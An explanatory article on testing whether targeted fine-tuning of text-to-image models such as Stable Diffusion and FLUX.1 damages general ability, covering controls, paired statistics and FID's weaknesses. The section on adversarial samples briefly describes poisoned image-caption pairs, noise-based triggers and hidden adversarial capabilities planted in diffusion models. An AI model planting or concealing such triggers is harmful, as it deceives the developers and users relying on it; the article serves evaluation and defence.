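# Testing whether targeted fine-tuning on adversarial samples damages a text-to-image model's general ability

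## Text-to-image models, targeted fine-tuning and utility checks

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Stable Diffusion, Imagen and FLUX.1 are well-known examples. Developers often train such a model further to change one narrow behaviour, for example to add a particular person's face or to stop the model from producing nudity or copying a painter's style. This is called *targeted fine-tuning*, and it turns a *base model* into a *tuned model*. The training material sometimes includes *adversarial samples*, which are prompts or images built to make a model fail. A *utility check* tests whether the tuned model still does its ordinary work as well as the base model. Much of the published evidence on such checks comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022, and newer models differ from it in ways that matter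 for testing.

### From prompt and noise to picture

Stable Diffusion follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), which has three parts. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The third part is a denoising network, a U-Net. Generation starts from a latent of random noise. The U-Net estimates the noise in the latent, a sampling routine removes some of it, and the cycle repeats for a few dozen steps. The autoencoder then expands the cleaned latent into an image.

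The prompt enters through cross-attention layers inside the denoising network. Each location in the latent produces a query vector, and each piece of the prompt produces a key and a value. For each location, the layer compares the query with the keys, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and returns a weighted mix of the values. *A-STAR* (2023) shows that, for a prompt with a cat and a bird, each word's attention map falls on the right animal. The same matrices compute the queries, keys and values for every prompt.

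Developers train the network on a simple exercise. They take an image and its caption *y*, compress the image to a latent *z*, and mix in random noise *ε*, in an amount that depends on a randomly drawn time step *t*. The network receives the noisy latent *z_t*, the time step and the encoded caption *τ(y)*, and has to predict the noise. The loss is the average squared error of the prediction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

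Here *θ* denotes the network's weights, and 𝔼 denotes the average over training pairs, noise draws and time steps. The original training averages over a vast range of captions, whereas targeted fine-tuning may average over only five.

Two generation settings matter when comparing models: the seed and the sampler. The seed is a number that fixes the random draws, including the starting noise. Some samplers are deterministic, adding no further randomness after that. *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models* (Beerens and Higham, 2025) describes one, DDIM. The same seed, prompt, settings and weights then produce the same picture, so a tester who changes only the weights can attribute any difference to the fine-tuning.

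The other setting is guidance. In the method that Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, the network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt *c* and one without any prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

A larger *w* improves individual images but makes them less varied. Guidance uses the model's prediction without a prompt to generate every image, so if fine-tuning shifts that prediction, it also affects images for prompts unrelated to the training data.

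Newer systems still generate images from noise, but with different components. According to Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, most leading ones replace the U-Net with a transformer and train it by flow matching, which uses a loss closely related to the one above. Some still use cross-attention. Others, including FLUX.1 and Z-Image, place text and image tokens in one joint sequence and let attention run both ways between them, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*. Autoregressive models instead predict an image piece by piece or from coarse scale to fine. Text encoders have also shifted from CLIP to large language models and vision-language models. An erasure method that edits only the cross-attention matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.4 therefore has no exact counterpart to edit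 in FLUX.1, and its safety results do not necessarily hold there.

### Which weights the fine-tuning changes

Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) used it in *DreamBooth*, a method for adding a particular pet or object to a model from three to five photographs, because tuning all layers gave the most faithful likenesses. Many other methods train only part of the model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts methods by the component they train, which may be only the cross-attention layers, the wider denoising network or the text encoder.

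Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that the text encoder has fewer parameters than the U-Net and converges faster, and that a tuned encoder can be reused in other diffusion models with the same kind of encoder. The drawback of tuning the encoder is that every prompt passes through it before reaching the denoiser, so the changes can also affect unrelated prompts.

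A third option, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced it for language models in *LoRA*, and image-model users have since adopted it widely. For a weight matrix *W₀* with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA learns a correction *BA*, where *B* has size *d × r*, *A* has size *r × k*, and the rank *r* is small. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with *r* = 4, LoRA trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million. *B* starts at zero, so the tuned model begins as an exact copy of the base model. After training, the developer can add *BA* to *W₀* and release a model of the usual size and shape. The correction then applies to every prompt, as a change from full fine-tuning would.

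### Three uses of adversarial samples

"Training on adversarial samples" covers three different practices. One is part of *concept erasure*, which means fine-tuning or editing a model so that it no longer generates a chosen concept. A slightly altered prompt can often bring the concept back, so researchers search for such prompts during training and train the model against them, as Zhang and colleagues do with AdvUnlearn. The developer intends the change and discloses it. The risk is that the training also damages the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues found that simply combining erasure with adversarial prompts visibly harmed ordinary images.

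Another practice uses images that look normal to a person but that an image classifier mislabels. Beerens and Higham cite earlier work in which a diffusion model trained partly on such images produced images that also fooled classifiers. They got a similar effect by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2. Because the generated images are meant to look normal, their good appearance is weak evidence that nothing is wrong with the model.

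The remaining case is poisoned image-caption pairs. An attacker plants mismatched or doctored pairs in the training data so that the model learns a false association or learns to respond to a *trigger*, an unusual input that causes behaviour the model does not show on ordinary prompts. In one attack that Beerens and Higham describe, the trigger is in the starting noise rather than in the wording of the prompt. The person running the fine-tuning may not know that the poisoned pairs are there.

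### Why narrow training spreads

Suppose a developer tunes a model on five photographs of one brown dog, each captioned "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token meant to become that dog's name. The tuned model draws the dog well, but the word "dog" was also in every caption, and nothing in the loss assigns the brown coat to [V] alone. Ruiz and colleagues observed that the model slowly loses the ability to draw other members of the class, which they called language drift. According to *SingleInsert* (2023), the likely cause is that training pulls the representation of the class word towards the source image along with the new name. Wolves share much of their representation with dogs, so a wolf may now come out browner, or with a pet's floppy ears, even though the training set contained no wolves.

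Fine-tuning on one concept can damage others because they share weights. Each gradient descent step that lowers the error on "dog" also changes matrices that process "wolf" and "teapot", and the loss usually has no term for either. For example, in the general form of the erasure loss that Kim and Qi give, training makes the tuned model's noise prediction for the erased phrase ("Van Gogh") match the base model's prediction for a substitute ("artist"). Any weights that achieve this match score equally well, even if the model can no longer generate teapots properly.

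To preserve the model's other behaviour during fine-tuning, developers usually add a loss term computed on a *retain set* of prompts or images. Ruiz and colleagues had the base model generate about 1,000 pictures of the new subject's class, such as "a dog", and trained on them alongside the new photographs. Zhang and colleagues penalise the tuned model when its noise prediction on a retained prompt differs from the base model's. The choice of retained material matters a good deal. *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance* (2025) reports that when outside portrait photographs replaced the self-generated pictures, the model could no longer properly draw "a man" or "a woman" after only a few training steps. The paper attributes this to the mismatch between those photographs and the base model's own output.

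*Catastrophic forgetting* is a model's loss of earlier abilities through later training. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) traces the idea to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and French in 1999.

Evidence from language models is mixed on whether LoRA prevents forgetting by training only a small number of parameters. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), the language model BERT learned several tasks in turn. Average forgetting on the earlier tasks was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. The LoRA models also ended with lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%, so they forgot less but also learned less. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found about equal forgetting under the two methods when LoRA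 covered all the attention and linear layers. According to *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), LoRA tends to reduce forgetting, but the remaining losses are still serious. These results don't establish whether LoRA protects image models, so developers who use it have as much reason to run a check as other developers.

The broadest evidence for image models comes from *Assessing Open-World Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, by Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion separately on ten concepts, including a lamp, a cat and a lighthouse, with about five images each. They then ran 10,000 real user prompts through the base model and each tuned model, using the same seeds. Most prompts were unrelated to the trained concept, yet many images changed, and some no longer matched their prompts at all. Images changed more when the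 prompt was close to the trained concept. Even the empty prompt, which guidance uses in generating every image, produced a different distribution of images. On one measure of distance between image sets, the tuned models' images were 0.59 from the base model's, compared with 0.02 between two base-model sets generated with different seeds.

Because a picture can change without getting worse, the same team also measured recognition. A denoising network can classify a photograph by adding noise to it and choosing the class name that gives the smallest prediction error. The table shows average accuracy on three image collections for DreamBooth and for Custom Diffusion, which trains only the key and value matrices in cross-attention.

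| Test images | Base model | After DreamBooth | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (everyday objects and animals) | 81.6% | 75.9% | 80.0% |
| Food | 71.1% | 65.5% | 65.3% |
| Aircraft | 23.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% |

Training far fewer weights helped on CIFAR10 but made almost no difference on the other two datasets. Some classes did much worse than these averages, with drops of over 60 percentage points; one tuned model mistook vacuum cleaners for microwaves, drills or laptops. Those drops are for the worst class among many, so they exaggerate the typical harm. The tests also measure recognising objects, which is not quite the same skill as drawing them. The average losses are harder to dismiss, because both methods already included the retain images that Ruiz and colleagues recommend.

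In their DreamBooth paper, Ruiz and colleagues had been more optimistic, writing that with a careful set-up, large diffusion models seem to take in new information without forgetting what they had already learned. The two papers conflict less than they first appear to, because Ruiz and colleagues concentrated on the new subject and its class, while Laria and colleagues looked across thousands of unrelated prompts. The drift appeared, to slightly varying degrees, in both older and newer models (Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 [dev] and Sana 1.6B), and also after fine-tuning for concept erasure.

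### What a utility check can establish

"Does the model still work?" breaks down into at least four questions, and a tuned model can pass on one and fail on another.

The most familiar check is image quality, meaning whether the pictures are as sharp, natural and varied as before. Testers usually measure it with FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), a distance between two sets of images. A high-quality picture can still show the wrong thing, so testers also check whether images match their prompts. The common measure for this is CLIPScore, which rates the overall similarity of image and text. Kim and Qi name FID and CLIPScore as the standard measures of whether erasure has left the rest of the model intact.

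An average over thousands of mixed prompts can easily hide damage to particular concepts, so these need a closer look. For example, given the prompt "a wolf in the snow", the tuned dog model could draw handsome animals in the snow that do well on both standard scores, even though every wolf resembles the developer's pet. A wolf is a *near neighbour*, a concept that is close in meaning to the *target concept* (the one the fine-tuning was meant to change) but should itself stay intact. Kim and Qi call the effect of erasure on such concepts under-studied, and give the example that removing Van Gogh might alter how a model paints other Impressionists.

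The fourth question is whether the model has acquired hidden behaviour. It differs from the others because ordinary prompts may never reveal the answer. Beerens and Higham's tampered model produced pictures that looked like the original's, and the fault showed up only when a classifier labelled them. Triggers are even harder to detect, because a tester who does not know the trigger can run 10,000 everyday prompts and never set it off.

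## Designing the before-and-after comparison

A utility check compares two models that should differ only in their weights. The starting noise, the sampler, the prompts and even the graphics card can also change the scores, so most of the design work is holding these fixed. Some choices are trustworthy only if the tester makes them before seeing any results.

1. Keep an exact copy of the base model, and record the sampler, number of steps, guidance strength, image size, numerical precision and software version.
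2. Fix the prompts, the scoring rules and the acceptance margin, which is the largest loss that will still count as preserved ability.
3. Generate images with both models from the same prompts and seeds, on the same hardware.
4. Strip the model names from the images, shuffle them and score them.
5. Compare the two models prompt by prompt before computing any averages.

Using the same hardware for both tests matters because even an unchanged model can give different results from one run to the next. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reran a language model on the same benchmark questions, and 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Changing the graphics card, the number of cards or the software library raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%, through rounding errors alone. A tester can measure the equivalent variation in an image model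 by running the base model twice with identical seeds.

Blind scoring matters most with human raters, who may look harder for faults in images they know came from the tuned model. It also helps with automatic scorers, because a tester who can see which model is losing may be tempted to move a threshold or discard a few "broken" prompts.

### Why both models should use the same seeds

The starting noise, set by the seed, strongly affects whether an image matches its prompt. In *All Seeds Are Not Equal*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four of some object in various settings and generated 480 images from each of five seeds. The best seed gave the right count 41.0% of the time and the worst 28.3%. Some seeds tend to spread objects out, while others crowd them into a small area where a few go missing. Seeds affect images so consistently that a classifier in *Good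 Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) could identify an image's seed with over 99.9% accuracy.

If the base model happened to get the best of those five seeds and the tuned model the worst, the tuned model would seem to have lost almost 13 points of counting accuracy without any change in its weights. Giving both models the same seeds removes this unfairness. It also makes the comparison more precise. If *B* and *T* are the base and tuned models' scores on a prompt, then

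$$\mathrm{Var}(T-B) = \mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(T,B)$$

When the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts, their scores have positive covariance, which reduces the variance of the difference between the scores. This benefit shrinks as fine-tuning moves the model further from the original, because the same initial noise then produces less similar images. The comparison remains valid, but it needs more prompts.

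Testers often generate several images per prompt. *Images Talk Back* (2026), which compares ways of guiding newer models such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, uses the 553 prompts of GenEval, a test of objects, counts, colours and positions. Each prompt gets six seeds, and every method starts from the same noise. The resulting 3,318 images per method are not independent trials, because six images of one difficult prompt tend to fail together. A simple remedy is to average the six scores for each prompt and treat the prompt as the unit of analysis. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a formal method for comparing two models on such clustered data.

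### The seed control

Even with paired seeds, a tester needs to know how big a difference chance can produce. In a *seed control*, the tester generates a second set of images from the base model with new seeds and compares it with the first set, just as they would compare a tuned model's images. This is essential for FID and other distances between image sets, which aren't zero even when the model is unchanged. In a control run by Laria and colleagues, FID averaged 31.3 between two sets of base-model images, compared with 46.0 between the base model and its DreamBooth versions. Without the control, a reader might have attributed the whole 46.0 to fine-tuning.

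When FID instead compares a model's output with a fixed set of reference images, repeated runs tend to agree closely. *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) ran three image generators with ten seeds each. For the unmodified generators, the standard deviation was between 0.16 and 0.33 for FID and 0.02 for CLIPScore, on which they scored about 25. An FID change of 0.1 on that test would be within chance variation, but a change of 3 would be far outside it.

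A score can have a large margin of error even when it varies little across seeds, because rerunning the same prompts doesn't measure how the score would change with different prompts. The choice of prompts is usually the larger source of uncertainty, as *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) warns about tests of vision-language models. In *Images Talk Back*, GenEval scores varied across seeds with a standard deviation of about a third of a percentage point, but for a model that scores near 70%, the standard error from the choice of 553 prompts can be as large as 2 points.

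### The neutral fine-tuning control

If the tuned model is worse than the base model, the cause may be the adversarial samples, or it may be that any fine-tuning of that length does similar damage. To separate the two, the tester trains a second copy of the base model on neutral data, with the same number of steps, learning rate, batch size and trainable weights. If the base model scores 70%, the neutral copy 69% and the tuned model 67%, then fine-tuning itself accounts for roughly 1 point of the loss and the adversarial samples for roughly 2.

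An experiment by He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, shows how misleading the comparison can be without this extra model. They edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to reduce gender stereotypes and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 1,220 anime pictures, keeping every intermediate version:

| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FID |
|---|---|
| Base model | 40.13 |
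| Edited only | 37.81 |
| Fine-tuned only | 71.41 |
| Edited, then fine-tuned | 72.88 |

Fine-tuning alone did nearly all the damage by this measure, though anyone who saw only the first and last rows might blame the edit. But anime pictures teach the model a new style, which affects FID, so a control trained on them would make almost any adversarial fine-tuning look harmless by comparison.

The best control differs from the real training only in the factor being tested. Li, Le and colleagues used such a control in a study meant to improve a model rather than protect it. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on its own pictures, using seeds that tend to produce the right number of objects, and counting accuracy rose from 37.5% to 48.5%. A control trained on pictures from random seeds reached 41.8%, so the choice of seeds explains about 6.7 of the 11 points and fine-tuning alone explains the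 other 4.3. With another model, PixArt-α, the same control gained only 0.7 points, so the effect of fine-tuning alone has to be measured separately for each model.

Results from language models also favour close matching. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs harmful training sets with controls that reuse the same prompts and change only the answers, except for one control made of secure computer code, which used different prompts. In one model, that control shifted behaviour by 0.275 on the paper's scale, while no other control exceeded 0.090. For poisoned image-caption pairs, a tester can build a matched control by keeping the captions and substituting clean images. This is harder in concept erasure because the prompts themselves are adversarial, so the closest available control uses ordinary prompts of similar length and subject.

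*SPQR* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated material can weaken an image model's earlier safety training. A quality score won't capture this, so the neutral copy should go through the whole set of tests. Training both versions more than once is also worthwhile if the budget allows, because two runs on identical data can produce slightly different models.

For a decision about release, the comparison with the base model still matters most, because users get the full 3-point loss in the example above, whichever part of the training caused it.

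### Choosing prompts in groups

Testers should score prompts in separate groups, because an average over mixed prompts can hide damage to particular concepts. The table gives examples for a model tuned to stop imitating Van Gogh.

| Group | Example prompt | What a drop in the score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Target concept | "a wheat field in the style of Van Gogh" | The fine-tuning is working |
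| Near neighbours | "a garden in the style of Monet" | Damage to related concepts |
| Unrelated everyday prompts | "a teapot on a kitchen table" | General damage |
| Hard compositional prompts | "three red cups to the left of a blue bowl" | Damage to counting, colour or position |
| Rare concepts | "an aye-aye on a branch" | Loss of things the model knew only weakly |

Prompts about the erased concept need their own score, because a successful erasure would otherwise count as a loss of ability. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) studied the removal of nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and excluded all prompts naming the erased concept from their general benchmarks. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) also separates prompts that name the concept from prompts that only suggest it through context. The indirect prompts test whether the erasure holds, so they don't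 belong in the general-ability score either.

Near neighbours are harder to choose, since a tester's own list will reflect what comes to mind. *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (2025) has a vision-language model list related concepts three times, merges the lists, and has the model rank the merged list three times by closeness to the target. The tester can then use the average ranks to check whether closer concepts degraded more. Komaei Koma and colleagues test even closer to the target by rewriting the unsafe prompts, so that "a naked man" becomes "a man". If the tuned model cannot draw the rewritten prompt, the erasure has removed more than it should.

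Rare concepts need more images per prompt. If the base model draws an aye-aye correctly only one time in ten, that rate can't fall far, and a tester with two or three images would probably miss the drop. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) used 50 seeds for each of 20 rare prompts.

### Keeping the retain set out of the test

The test prompts must not come from the retain set. The training loss rewards the tuned model for behaving like the base model on those prompts, so a good score on them shows that the training worked as designed but is very weak evidence of how the model behaves on other prompts.

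*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a language model trained to forget the Challenger disaster. The model seemed to forget only that topic when a benchmark tested retention with the same questions used in training. A wider set of questions, ranging from the Space Shuttle in general to distant subjects, showed that it had forgotten too much. The paper uses the most distant topics only for evaluation.

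New prompts from the same source as the training prompts are better than reused ones, but they still make the model look better than it is. Captions from one collection share a style and a range of subjects, so training on some of them improves results on the rest. AdvUnlearn has this overlap because it draws on COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs, for both its retain set and its test prompts. When the retain set comes from COCO, testers should take everyday prompts from another source.

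An automated check can catch the most obvious overlaps between training and test prompts. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), a study of language models, converts each prompt to a standard form, computes a short digital fingerprint of it, and confirms that no fingerprint appears in both pools. It also never uses test prompts to decide when to stop training. Fingerprints don't catch paraphrases, such as "a dog on the beach" and "a dog at the seaside", which is another reason to take training and test prompts from separate sources.

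### Why "no significant difference" does not show preservation

Many reports of preserved ability rely on a test that found no significant difference between the models. An ordinary significance test assumes the models are equal unless the data show otherwise. A small, noisy test seldom detects a difference, so a damaged model is more likely to pass when the tester collects less data.

A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. As *Suitability Filter* (2025) explains, it starts from the assumption that the new model is worse by more than the margin, and the data have to rule this out. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, put the two rules side by side. Let *D* be the measured change (tuned minus base), *σ* its standard error, *ε* the margin, and *z* a number that sets the confidence level:

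$$\text{no harm detected: } D + z\sigma \ge -\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{margin met: } D - z\sigma \ge -\varepsilon$$

The one-sign difference between the rules has a large effect. In the paper's example, a model's true loss is 20 points, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. The model passes the first rule 56% of the time and the second less than 0.1% of the time.

#### The paired calculation

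Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts through both models, with one image each, and marks every image right or wrong. On most prompts the models agree. On *b* = 90 prompts only the base model is right, and on *c* = 70 only the tuned model is. The loss is (90 − 70)/1,000, or 2.0 percentage points. For *N* prompts the standard error of this paired difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}\,} = \frac{\sqrt{159.6}}{1000} \approx 0.0126$$

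or about 1.26 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The right-hand column below shows the same calculation for 10,000 prompts with the same rates of disagreement.

| | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the base model right | 90 | 900 |
| Only the tuned model right | 70 | 700 |
| Change in accuracy | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |
| Standard error | 1.26 points | 0.40 points |
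| 95% interval | −4.5 to +0.5 | −2.8 to −1.2 |
| Significant loss? | No | Yes |
| Meets a 3-point margin? | No | Yes |

With 1,000 prompts, the interval includes zero, so a tester using a conventional significance test would report "no significant difference". But the interval also extends to −4.5, so the data are compatible with a loss well over 3 points, and the model fails the margin. With 10,000 prompts, the tester can be confident both that the model got worse and that it lost less than 3 points. The model passes because the tester had decided beforehand that a loss of this size was tolerable.

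The loss depends only on the 160 disagreements and the total number of prompts, *N*. If the base model were right on 70% of the 1,000 prompts and the tuned model on 68%, ignoring the pairing and treating the scores as independent would give a standard error of about 2.1 points instead of 1.26. For typical compressed language models, Kübler and colleagues estimate that this mistake overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. For scores that are not simply right or wrong, they use a permutation test, which swaps the two models' labels at random many times to see how large a difference chance would produce.

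#### Setting the margin and the number of prompts

The margin should reflect how much loss would matter to the model's users, and the tester has to choose it before seeing the results. Sometimes the size of the test limits the choice. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, states that it set its 2-point margin by what 2,000 test items can resolve rather than by how much harm an error would do. In the example above, even if the measured loss on 1,000 prompts were zero, the interval would extend about 2.5 points on either side, so the test could not rule out a 2-point loss.

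The number of prompts needed depends heavily on how much fine-tuning actually lowers the score. Suppose the models disagree on 16% of prompts and the margin is 3 points. If fine-tuning does no harm, about 1,400 prompts give an 80% chance of meeting the margin. If it lowers the score by 2 points, the same chance requires about 12,500. A short pilot run on separate prompts can estimate the disagreement rate.

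### Testing many categories at once

An overall average can stay level while one ability declines. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested erasure methods on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with eight categories of compositional prompts. After erasure with ACE, the mean score was unchanged to three decimal places, at 0.321, but the score for placing objects in two-dimensional relations, such as left and right, fell from 0.117 to 0.080, a relative loss of 31%. Gains in texture and shape offset this loss. Another method, UCE, raised the mean by 1.2% while the same spatial category fell by 22%. The base model was already poor at these prompts, so these large percentage losses are fairly small in absolute terms, but a developer would still want to know about them.

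Testing each category separately solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent categories and a 5% error rate in each, an undamaged model has a 64% chance of showing at least one "significant" loss. The usual correction (Bonferroni's) divides the 5% by the number of tests. Kübler and colleagues instead suggest three ways of combining the categories into a single test. Pooling the disagreements from all categories works well when damage is spread thinly. Comparing the largest drop in any category with the largest drop that chance would produce works better when only one category has suffered. Fisher's method, a compromise between the two, combines the categories' p-values, each of which is the probability of seeing a drop at least that large if the models were equally good.

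Those corrections apply to the search for harm. To claim that *every* category meets its margin, the tester can use the full 5% significance level for each, as Zhang, Wu and Qian show. A model that has lost too much in one category can be approved only if it wrongly passes that category's test, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other categories there are.

In their simulation, a model's loss was slightly beyond the margin in one of 32 categories, each with 512 examples. Under the rule "no harm detected", with the usual correction for multiple tests, the model passed in 99.7% of trials. With a single category, it passed in 92.7%, so the correction had made a weak safeguard weaker. When every category had to meet its margin, the model passed in 2.6% of trials.

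The stricter rule also rejects many good models. If a harmless model has an 80% chance of passing in each of five independent categories, it has only a 33% chance of passing them all. When Zhang, Wu and Qian tried their procedure on small networks that read handwritten digits, with about 36 test examples per digit and a 3-point margin, it rejected every new model. Their cautious statistical bound contributed to this, but no method could have worked well with so few examples. A tester with a fixed budget will usually do better with a few large groups than with dozens of small ones.

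### Choosing a checkpoint on the test prompts

Fine-tuning produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and developers want to release the best one. If they pick it by its score on the test prompts, the final result will be too favourable, because the top score is partly luck. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the margin allowed. Approving any candidate that passed an ordinary 5% test led to a bad release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% threshold by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. Their candidates were independent, whereas neighbouring checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so the real inflation should be smaller.

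Image researchers often choose settings using test data. *Images Talk Back* ran every setting of its method on the full test sets and marked the best. GenEval scores on one version of FLUX.1 ranged from 0.607 to 0.685 across settings. The paper tuned competing methods the same way, which makes the ranking fairer, but the best scores are probably still a little too high.

It is safest to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and test it once on another. If it fails and the developer trains it further, the next attempt needs fresh test prompts. Each updated model should also be compared with the original base model, not just the previous version. Otherwise, five successive updates could each lose 2 points and pass a 3-point margin, even though the total loss is 10 points.

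### When to use human raters

Automatic scorers can handle thousands of images, but some judgments need people. In a study by He and colleagues, human raters judged whether images were unsafe, because existing detectors often failed. The raters' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.717, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Realism and visual appeal are also hard to score automatically. In *WISE* (2025), a benchmark of world knowledge in image generation, five people independently scored each image for realism, aesthetic quality and consistency with the prompt.

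The question put to raters determines what the comparison measures. Laria and colleagues asked 24 people which of two images looked more like the base model's image, randomizing the left and right positions. This measures how far a model has drifted. But a tuned model's image can be different and just as good, so a tester who wants to know whether the model got worse should show raters the prompt and ask which image fits it better.

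People can also check the automatic scorer where its mistakes matter most. In the worked example, the result depends on 160 prompts, and one person could review those image pairs in an afternoon. Reviewing a random sample of the other 840 would also help catch cases where the scorer marked both images right when one was wrong.

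## Checking image quality: FID and related distances

Most published utility checks measure image quality with FID. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh et al., 2026) lists twelve methods for making text-to-image models safer. Eleven were published with FID scores, nine of them on COCO. FID is good at detecting changes in the overall look of a model's images but poor at detecting failures on a small group of prompts, and it can improve while the model's general ability declines.

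### How FID works

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) to compare GANs, an earlier kind of image generator. The calculation has four steps.

1. Resize every image to 299 by 299 pixels and run it through Inception-v3, a network that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes.
2. Keep the 2,048 numbers from the network's last pooling layer, just before it chooses a class. These numbers are the image's features.
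3. For each set of images, compute the mean of every feature (*m*) and the covariance matrix (*C*), which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
4. Compute the distance between the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_1 - m_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C_1 + C_2 - 2\,(C_1 C_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The squared difference between the means grows when the average image changes. The Tr term (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) grows when the variety of images changes. The formula gives the Fréchet distance between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Real image features don't follow such a distribution, so two sets of images can differ even when their means and covariances match and the FID is zero.

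COCO is the usual reference dataset for text-to-image models. The tester takes 30,000 of its captions, or 10,000 in some papers, generates one image for each, and compares the results with real COCO photographs. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) calls the 30,000-image version the de facto standard.

### Why a small group of failures barely registers

With a single feature, the formula reduces to

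$$\mathrm{FID} = (m_1 - m_2)^2 + (s_1 - s_2)^2$$

where *s* is the standard deviation. Suppose the base model's images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on this feature. Fine-tuning then shifts some of the images by 3 standard deviations and leaves the rest alone.

| Share of images that shift | New mean | New standard deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 1.04 | 0.003 |
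| 10% | 0.30 | 1.35 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 |

If 1% of the test prompts mention horses and the tuned model can no longer draw one, the distance is about 0.003, or one three-thousandth of what it would be if every image had shifted. If each image were marked right or wrong instead, the average would fall by one percentage point. The distance is so small because, for small groups, it grows roughly with the square of the group's share. A real FID adds up the effects on 2,048 features, but the squaring applies to each of them.

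Comparing images prompt by prompt avoids this dilution. In their test with 10,000 user prompts, Laria and colleagues used CLIP features to measure how similar each tuned model's image was to the base model's. An unchanged model would score 1 on every pair, but the tuned models had a long tail of very dissimilar pairs. A tester can sort the prompts by similarity and check the lowest hundred pairs for a common subject, such as horses.

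### Comparing with real photographs or with the base model's images

FID compares a model's images with a reference set, and the choice of reference determines what the score measures. Using real photographs tests whether the tuned model's images look realistic, while using the base model's images tests whether the output has changed. The comparison with the base model needs the seed control described earlier, and a large distance there doesn't necessarily mean the images got worse.

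The FID calculation doesn't use the prompts, so the score can improve while a model gets worse at following them. This is true even when the reference images are real photographs, which a tester might prefer because a lower FID then seems to mean a better model. If a tuned model drew cats for every dog prompt and dogs for every cat prompt, in equal numbers, its FID could stay the same. In one safety-tuned model that Yousaf and colleagues tested, FID improved from 17.23 to 16.23 although the model followed prompts less well.

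FID can also be misleading when COCO is the reference dataset. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 using between 15 and 50 denoising steps. More steps generally gave better images, according to a separate quality score. With two collections of face photographs as the reference, FID improved along with quality. With COCO, Flickr30K or ImageNet, which cover a much wider range of subjects, FID got worse as the images got better.

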